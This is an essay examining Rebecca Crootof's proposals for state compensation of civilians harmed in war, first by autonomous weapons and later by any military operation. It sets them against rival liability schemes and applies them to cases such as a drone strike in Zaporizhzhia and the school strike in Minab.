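An example with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose a navy values a year of robot patrols in a busy strait at $30 million. The robots have a 4 per cent chance of sinking a passenger ship that year, which would cause $2 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $80 million. A better sensor, costing $5 million, would halve the risk and cut the expected harm to $40 million. Reasonable care requires the sensor, and no other precaution is worth its cost.

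| $ million a year | Negligence rule | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Military value of the patrols | 30 | 30 |
| Cost of the sensor | −5 | −5 |
| Compensation the navy expects to pay | 0 | −40 |
| Result for the navy | +25 | −15 |

Under the negligence rule, the navy buys the sensor and sends out the robots, even though the expected harm exceeds their military value. Under strict liability, the navy keeps them in port or uses them somewhere safer. If patrols in emptier waters were worth $15 million and carried $5 million of expected harm, the navy would still come out $5 million ahead after paying for the sensor. Crootof hopes states will make adjustments like this and protect their weapons better against hacking, since they would also pay for harm done by hacked weapons. A navy that valued patrols in the busy strait at $100 million would send the robots there under either rule, but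 under strict liability the victims' families would receive compensation. All this assumes that the navy treats compensation as a real cost.

The state's only defence would be contributory negligence. It would have to prove that the victim knowingly took an unreasonable risk, for example by sailing into a minefield despite warnings. Crootof limits strict liability to autonomous weapons and thinks negligence may be the better rule when other weapons malfunction.

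Crootof's proposal is less strict than it sounds, because a war tort, as she defined it in 2016, requires a serious violation of international humanitarian law. She assumes that sinking the cruise ship is one. But lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the rule of distinction when its forces hit civilians by reasonable mistake. If it does not, a navy that used a well-tested robot with care may have committed no violation, and the families would again have to look for a careless act. To close this loophole, states would have to agree that an autonomous weapon's attack on civilians is a breach regardless of what the people behind it believed.

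### Where victims could bring a claim

Crootof discusses several ways to bring claims against states. A protocol to her proposed framework convention could restate the law of state responsibility and require its members to allow claims in their own courts, which might mean giving up their immunity. The International Court of Justice already hears disputes between states, but only with their consent. In 2016 just 72 of the UN's 193 members accepted its jurisdiction in advance, and China, France, Russia and the United States did not. A special tribunal for autonomous weapons might attract more states because joining it would not expose them to other kinds of suit. Independent officials, whom Crootof calls "International Representative Plaintiffs", could bring cases there for victims who lack the money to sue and whose governments will not sue for them.

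A single country could also let its courts hear such claims from anywhere in the world. The American Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners sue over certain violations of international law, might already allow some of these claims against individuals. Crootof prefers an international system, because governments resent being judged by one another's courts.

Crootof acknowledges that states have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for environmental damage and that few have come into force. She expects a treaty on autonomous weapons to fare better because a massacre by a machine would cause an outcry, and judges would then stretch criminal law to find a culprit. Governments should prefer paying compensation to seeing the law stretched this way. But they have had little reason to worry so far, since nobody faced criminal charges over Flight 655 or the Kunduz hospital, although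 people took part in both decisions to fire.

### Is the gap new?

In a report published a year before Crootof's article, Human Rights Watch took the same view of criminal law as Crootof but doubted that civil claims could provide accountability. The report mainly covers the United States, where claimants generally have the best chance. The US government is immune from suits over policy choices, combat and events abroad, and the families of Flight 655's passengers lost their case because of this immunity. Contractors are usually protected too if they built what the government specified and did not hide known dangers. Even without immunity, a civilian's death would not prove that the weapon was defective, because lawful attacks also kill civilians.

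In its report, Human Rights Watch also considers paying victims without proof of fault. It doubts that many governments would agree, and says that compensation is not accountability because it neither deters nor condemns. The point about deterrence is too strong, since a large enough bill would keep the navy in the example out of the strait. Human Rights Watch is right that compensation doesn't condemn, but Crootof's scheme is for cases in which no individual deserves condemnation. Human Rights Watch also accepts that responsibility would fall fairly easily on the state that used the weapon, and the gap it describes is in personal responsibility.

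Dickinson, a law professor at George Washington University, replies to Crootof. She accepts Crootof's analysis of criminal law but finds it unclear what "war torts" add, since states are already responsible for violations. She also points out that few courts could hear the claims. Crootof's own statement that her plan mostly clarifies existing law supports the first objection, though strict liability and independent plaintiffs would be real additions. The second objection has become stronger because states have not created a tribunal to hear such claims.

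Dickinson suggests administrative accountability, in which internal inquiries can discipline people and change procedures without proof of a crime. After the Kunduz strike, investigators found that the aircraft had taken off before receiving the list of protected sites and that its video link had failed. Officers who had the list and the target's coordinates did not notice that the target was on the list. The defence secretary then ordered reviews of training, rules of engagement and command systems. Such an inquiry can prevent a repeat, which a payment alone might not. But it depends on the military's willingness to investigate itself, and it does not compensate anyone.

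A more basic objection is that human soldiers also leave an accountability gap. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately and stays calm. Real soldiers are biased, frightened and tired, and he expects machines eventually to obey the law better than they do. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank is not a criminal either, so Heller thinks the gap left by machines matters only if it is larger than the one left by soldiers. He is responding to the general case against autonomous weapons, not to Crootof's compensation plan.

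In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) answers that nobody can make this comparison properly, because there are no good statistics on human targeting errors and no agreed error rate for machines. Human and machine errors are also hard to separate. For example, users of Lavender, an Israeli program that marks people as targets, reportedly spent about twenty seconds checking each name. Bo agrees that an accountability gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable, and she wants criminal law to pay more attention to failures of supervision and foreseeable risks. She quotes Crootof's 2022 article in support but does not discuss the 2016 proposal. Heller (2025) replied to her and his other critics in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*.

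Heller seems right that the accountability gap is not unique to machines. That weakens Crootof's claim that autonomous weapons disrupt a system of accountability that otherwise works, but not her arguments from danger and from the difficulty of proof. It also raises the question of why victims of human mistakes should not be paid too, which Crootof asks at the end of the article and leaves for later work.

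The philosopher John Danaher goes further than Heller, arguing that such gaps are sometimes good. His article, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, concerns hard choices and is more about moral responsibility than legal liability. Crootof reviewed it warmly in October 2022 for Jotwell, an online journal of scholarly recommendations, under the title "The Argument for Not Closing Accountability Gaps". Danaher's view is compatible with Crootof's proposal, since a state can compensate a family even if it would be wrong to blame anyone for the death.

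### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

Accountability was also at issue before the CCW conference of November 2026, for which government experts had drafted a report. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes that the draft covers human control before and during a weapon's use but gives no responsibility to the companies that build the weapons. He also thinks it fails when jamming cuts the link to a drone, because liability then depends only on what the operators did before launch, and they may never have seen the actual target. He wants binding duties for states and liability for manufacturers.

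His criticism is strongest when applied to prosecuting individuals. Launching a drone that is likely to hit civilians once it loses contact can itself be reckless, and a state remains responsible for its weapons even when no one is in contact with them. Crootof would not need a separate rule for manufacturers, because she treats the state as standing in for everyone who designed, built and used the weapon.

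Castellanos-Jankiewicz's main example is a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip and had no link to a human. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people taking shelter.

How autonomous the drone was depends on the target its operators set. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that they chose a category of target. The drone meets Crootof's definition if it was looking for any tanks of the right kind, but not if its operators sent it to one particular station, because then they had selected the target themselves and the drone only had to fly there. Either way, the deaths seem to have resulted from a flying error that an ordinary guided missile could also make.

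Whether the families have a claim depends more on the status of the tanks than on the drone. If the tanks were civilian property, the operators deliberately attacked a civilian object, and Russia owes reparation under existing law. If the tanks supplied the Ukrainian army, they may have been a lawful target. In that case, if the attackers also took proper precautions and did not expect excessive harm, the three deaths would involve no violation, and the families would receive nothing even under the 2016 proposal.

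## From autonomous weapons to all civilian harm, and the rival plans

The 2016 proposal covers only violations of international humanitarian law, so it may miss the accidents that worried Crootof most. Careful officers who use well-tested machines may break no rule even when those machines kill civilians.

In *War Torts* (2022), Crootof no longer required a violation. States would pay for "both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict that cause civilian harm", whatever weapon they used. Under this wider definition of a war tort, the family living next to the ammunition depot has a claim even if the commander who ordered the strike obeyed every rule. Ronen had analysed such a duty in *Avoid or compensate?* (2009), and Reisman, in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict* (2013), had questioned why a state that lawfully kills foreigners or destroys their property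 should owe them no remedy.

Crootof's talks, listed on her University of Richmond School of Law page, show when her subject widened. In October 2019 she spoke on "War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapon Systems". By summer 2020 her title was "The Cost of Accidents in Armed Conflict", and in February 2021 it was "War Torts: State Liability for Unintended Civilian Harms". In December 2022 she based the wider proposal partly on her earlier complaint that war crimes trials distract from unintended harm. She added that wars have moved into cities and that states choose weapons that protect their own troops, which shifts the danger to civilians.

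Crootof treats the wider proposal as a continuation of the first. In *Front- and Back-End Accountability for Military AI* (2024), she stood by her earlier arguments and asked for a way to compensate "all harmed civilians". But the change is substantial, because in 2016 she mostly wanted to enforce a duty that states already had, and since 2022 she has wanted to create a new one covering lawful strikes.

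### Designing a scheme

In *Implementing War Torts* (2023), Crootof turned to the practical questions. She maps the options but has been reluctant to recommend particular ones, because most involve a political trade-off.

Under Crootof's 2022 proposal, as under her 2016 one, states would pay. Abraham points out in *Frameworks for Accountability* that the 2022 article leaves open whether injured civilians or their governments would have the right to claim. If only governments can claim, they can also trade the claims away in a peace treaty, as they do now.

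A scheme must also specify which harms count and how directly the attack must have caused them. Suppose a lawful strike on a power station kills a passer-by, breaks windows across the district and cuts power to a hospital, where a patient on a ventilator dies. A scheme limited to death and serious injury excludes the windows, and one limited to the effects of the blast excludes the patient's death. Broader rules compensate more of the people the attack hurt, but they make the total cost higher and harder to predict, which gives states less reason to join.

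Crootof presents strict liability as better for victims and a reasonable-care standard as better for states, and does not choose between them. But only strict liability closes the gap that her 2022 proposal was meant to close. A commander who destroys the depot after taking every feasible precaution has arguably taken reasonable care, even though she expects three people next door to die. Under a reasonable-care standard, their families would again get nothing.

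Crootof also considers what defences a state might raise. It might argue on substance that the victim was helping to fire a mortar, or on procedure that the claim came too late. The main remedy would be money for funerals, prostheses and repairs, though she thinks victims also need acknowledgement and respect.

The possible institutions range from a court to something like an insurer. A tribunal, where victim and state argue their cases, can establish what happened and hold a particular state to account, but it is slow. A claims commission can process large numbers of similar claims with less evidence for each. Crootof's model is the UN commission that handled claims from Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. It paid out about $52 billion, but the Security Council had imposed it on a defeated state and funded it from Iraqi oil revenue. The council could not do that to a permanent member, which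 could veto the decision.

Crootof also suggests combining the two, as the American fund for victims of the 11 September 2001 attacks did. Claimants could take a quick and fairly certain payment or sue for a fuller hearing. National courts could have a role too. A war torts body could defer to national compensation systems, just as the International Criminal Court leaves a case to national prosecutors who are handling it properly.

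The difficulty of proving harm in court is a reason to prefer a commission. In February 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for wrongful injuries during the war there. The court could not count every death or looted house, so it awarded lump sums without saying how it had calculated them. Abraham reports that one judge described the sums as "snatched from thin air". Crootof suggests that a commission working like an insurer would have fewer such problems.

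### Ukraine as an opportunity

After Russia invaded Ukraine, Crootof argued for a permanent body. In November 2022 the UN General Assembly declared that Russia must make reparation and recommended a register of the damage. Ukraine and other states were planning an international claims commission, and some politicians hoped to fund compensation from roughly $300 billion in frozen Russian assets. Crootof welcomed the plan but objected that a commission for one war would leave "less politically popular civilian populations" with nothing. She compared the moment to 1945, when German aggression led to the Nuremberg trials, which were followed by tribunals for particular wars and eventually the International Criminal Court.

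The comparison also supports the one-off approach. The permanent court opened more than half a century after Nuremberg, and the temporary tribunals helped prepare the way for it. States have since chosen a commission for Ukraine alone. Just Security's May 2026 digest, *U.S.-Israel-Iran War*, lists an update on the convention establishing the commission.

Ukraine is also an awkward example for a scheme that covers lawful harm, because the invasion was illegal. The law professor Adil Haque has argued that Russia may therefore owe reparation for all the damage it directly caused in combat, including damage from strikes that obeyed humanitarian law. Abraham thinks the Congo judgment supports this only for occupied territory. If Haque is right, most Ukrainian victims of Russian attacks already have a legal claim, even if nobody can collect on it. The scheme would instead give new claims to people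 harmed by states fighting lawfully. A permanent body could require Ukraine to pay for civilians killed by its own lawful shelling, and require the states that support Ukraine to pay for civilian harm in their next air campaign.

### Whether a duty to pay implies a wrong

Abraham, who teaches law at University College London, makes the most developed objection to the 2022 article. He accepts that tort law can help to develop international law, but thinks Crootof applies it to war without adapting it. She had argued that domestic law often makes people pay for harm from lawful activities, such as keeping a dog or putting on a fireworks show. Abraham replies that the dog's owner pays for the bite, which is a wrong, not for keeping the dog. In his example, he wrongs a passer-by if a badly secured plant pot falls from his window and hits her. If she instead turns out to be severely allergic to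 the lavender in the pot, he has harmed her but owes her nothing.

Abraham argues that in peacetime, people may not injure one another without consent or authority, so an injury is usually evidence of a wrong. In war, injuring people is permitted and partly the aim, so the laws of war have to specify which losses are wrongs. If a state must make reparation for a civilian death in a lawful strike, the law treats that death as both permissible collateral damage and a wrong.

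This contradiction arises only if every duty to pay implies a wrong, and in domestic law some do not. Abraham himself cites a 1910 Minnesota case in which a crew kept its ship tied to a dock during a storm. The crew acted prudently, but the ship's owner still had to pay for the damage to the dock. Abraham says that the law imputes fault in such cases, though it is hard to see what a prudent crew did wrong. He allows that this rule could apply in war, but suggests limiting it to a state's own subjects, since otherwise a state might have to compensate even enemy soldiers. Limiting the rule to civilians would also avoid that result.

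Ronen had already described a "quasi-strict" liability, under which the attacker must pay regardless of fault but has not committed an internationally wrongful act by causing the injury. Cox calls the whole field "belligerent liability", which avoids the word "tort". He defines it as reparations or other compensation that states must pay for wartime harm to civilians or their property.

Abraham disagrees with Crootof less than he first appears to. He concedes there may be good practical reasons to compensate people for losses nobody wrongfully caused, provided the scheme has its own justification, as workers' compensation does. Crootof had suggested running a fault-based tribunal alongside a no-fault administrative scheme. Abraham calls this "apt", but thinks it turns her new liability regime into a general recommendation to develop existing law in the spirit of tort.

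His own plan also has two parts. Under international law, only states could bring claims, and only against other states for breaches of the law of war, with higher damages if the war itself was unlawful. Civilians would sue in national courts. In *Tort Liability in Warfare*, he argues that civilians keep their private rights during a war, so violating them creates an ordinary duty to remedy the wrong. In his view, a soldier has no justification for harming civilians if he breaks either the law of war or his army's own rules of engagement, which may be stricter. But the family next to the depot would have no claim if the strike complied with both.

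### How strict liability would affect both sides

Ronen considers whether liability for lawful harm would protect civilians or endanger them. Attackers who must pay for every casualty have a reason to attack less often. But they may also lose part of their reason to obey the law if a lawful strike and an unlawful one that each kill three people cost the state the same. Abraham's higher damages for unlawful wars would not solve this, but a surcharge for unlawful attacks could.

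The duty would also fall on states fighting in self-defence. A small country driving an invader out of its towns might owe more than a country that bombs from a distance, which could discourage it from fighting at all. Insurgents may have no money and no court that can reach them, so the rule might burden only one side.

The First Additional Protocol also requires the side under attack to keep military targets away from populated areas as far as feasible. If the attacker pays for everyone who dies, a defender who puts a rocket launcher beside a block of flats makes each strike on it more expensive for the enemy. A compensation scheme could address this by making the defender pay part of the compensation. Ronen concludes that a moral commitment to victims may justify strict liability, but that states would have to fine-tune the duty to compensate and how they enforce it.

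### A compensation scheme without a tort

In *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, Donilon, Hathaway and Squires (2026) propose that states compensate any civilian harmed by their military operations. They model the plan on workers' compensation. For eighty years, American law has required employers or the government to compensate civilian contractors injured or killed by the hazards of war. The plan would avoid Abraham's objection, since workers' compensation does not treat an accident at work as a wrong. Oddly, if a missile now kills an American contractor and the Afghan shopkeeper next to him, the contractor's family has a statutory claim, while any payment to the shopkeeper's family depends on an officer's discretion.

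The plans compare as follows, with the existing American practice for reference.

| Plan | Who pays | Does fault matter? | Where claims go | Likely incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War torts, 2016 version | The state that fielded an autonomous weapon | Nobody need prove carelessness, but there must be a serious violation | International or national courts | Use these weapons less or more safely |
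| War torts since 2022 | The state that caused the harm | Lawful acts count; the standard of care is open | A permanent international body, perhaps with national systems | Report and reduce all civilian harm |
| Abraham | The state that broke the rules | Yes | States claim internationally; civilians sue in national courts | Obey the rules; harm within them costs nothing |
| Donilon and colleagues | The state whose operation caused the harm | No | A compensation programme like the one for contractors | Governments see the cost of the harm they do |
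| American condolence payments | The United States, if it chooses | No | The military | Weak, since it can choose to pay nothing |

Donilon and colleagues' plan needs the least international agreement, because one country could adopt it alone. It also depends most on that country's goodwill, because its legislature could later abolish the programme.

### Whether payments change how states fight

Crootof hopes that liability would make armies more careful, partly because a central system of claims would show where and why civilians die. But Abraham reports that she questions in her 2022 article whether the threat of paying would itself make states take more care. He agrees, citing his own review of theoretical and empirical work on tort liability and combat, though he thinks liability can influence states in other ways. An economic analysis in *Compensation for civilian casualties in armed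 conflicts and theory of liability* (2010) also suggests that compensating civilians has minimal effect on the risks they face.

The sums help to explain why. Britain awarded £32 million for more than 6,600 cases of civilian harm in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026). That is less than £5,000 a case on average, in wars that cost Britain tens of billions. Even much higher awards might not change a government's plans. Donilon and colleagues count more than 400,000 civilians killed directly by the wars that the United States and its allies waged after 2001. A hypothetical award of $100,000 for each death would total $40 billion over two decades. That would matter enormously to the families but would be a small part of what the wars cost, even though it includes many deaths that America's opponents caused. In the earlier example of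 the navy's robots, liability changed the decision because a single accident cost $2 billion, and few air strikes would cost that much.

The American record is better evidence about voluntary payment than about deterrence. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American units made ex gratia payments, which a state makes without accepting a legal duty to pay. The units lacked adequate guidelines, and Tracy (2007), in *Responsibility to Pay*, found that each took its own approach, so victims were treated unequally. The United States later limited condolence payments to "friendly" civilians and justified them as a tool against insurgents. Congress set aside millions of dollars, but Thompson and colleagues write that the Pentagon often reported paying little or nothing, even where it acknowledged the harm. No army has had to budget for compulsory payments to every civilian it harms, so nobody has tested Crootof's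 proposal directly.

There is better evidence that armies can reduce harm by studying their mistakes. Crootof cites a review of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the incidents that harmed civilians in Afghanistan. Special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed fewer civilians. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted an action plan to prevent and respond to civilian harm, and by Crootof's count hired about 166 people to carry it out. The Pentagon did this without any tort liability, partly because it wanted to fight more effectively.

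But in May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had not fully carried out any of the plan's eleven objectives, and by then the Trump administration had removed most of the programme's staff. Crootof thinks legal liability would create incentives that careless leaders would find harder to undo. The programme's decline gives her some support, since an army's own interest in effectiveness did not protect it. However, federal law already required a civilian harm policy, and Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* describes the department as violating both the policy and the law. A government that ignores its own legislature might also refuse to pay an international commission.

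### The school in Minab

Crootof returned to the subject in April 2026, after the missile strike on the school in Minab, Iran. She dates the strike to March, not 28 February, and reports at least 175 dead, while Thompson and colleagues report more than 150, including 120 children.

Days before the strike, the Pentagon had a public dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had told it that the Claude model was not reliable enough for use with autonomous weapons. This led to speculation that Claude Gov, the version for defence work, had helped to choose the school as a target. Crootof thinks this is the wrong thing to argue about, because the Pentagon used a deeply flawed process for selecting targets and had dismantled the offices that might have improved it. The school was probably targeted because of bad data, which can mislead an analyst with or without AI.

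She compares the Minab attack with two in Afghanistan, the 2015 attack on the Kunduz hospital and an American strike in August 2021 that killed ten misidentified civilians, seven of them children. In both, the operators took ambiguous information as confirmation that their target was legitimate. AI can repeat that error faster and across more targets. Her explanation of Minab is provisional because the Pentagon had still not released its investigation in August.

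The two versions of Crootof's proposal would give the families different claims. Nothing so far indicates that the missile selected the school on its own, so the strict liability she proposed in 2016 would probably not apply. The families would have to show that the attackers broke the law, using evidence that the Pentagon holds. Under the wider version with strict liability, they would need to show only that an American missile killed their children. They would have a right to compensation even if a person chose the target and the mistake was reasonable.

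AI's role in the argument has changed since 2016. In Crootof's 2024 article, military AI matters because it may increase accidental and incidental harm, much of it lawful. This concern extends well beyond autonomous weapons, which, as Just Security notes, are only one of the military uses of AI that may affect civilians. It also extends to design, and during her year at DARPA, Crootof worked on getting engineers to consider such harm early. In one programme on urban reconnaissance, an ethics working group asked for a clearer, less biasing interface. The engineers welcomed the advice as good engineering, and the changes gave operators more information and options. Crootof does not think designers should be legally liable for such design choices.

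The wider proposal would treat victims more consistently, since a family's claim would no longer depend on the kind of weapon that killed their relative. It would also place a much heavier burden on states, which would have to pay for harm from the ordinary conduct of any war they fought. Under the 2016 proposal, they could avoid the new liability by not fielding autonomous weapons. Crootof admits that arguing for the wider proposal in 2026 "feels like shouting into the wind".
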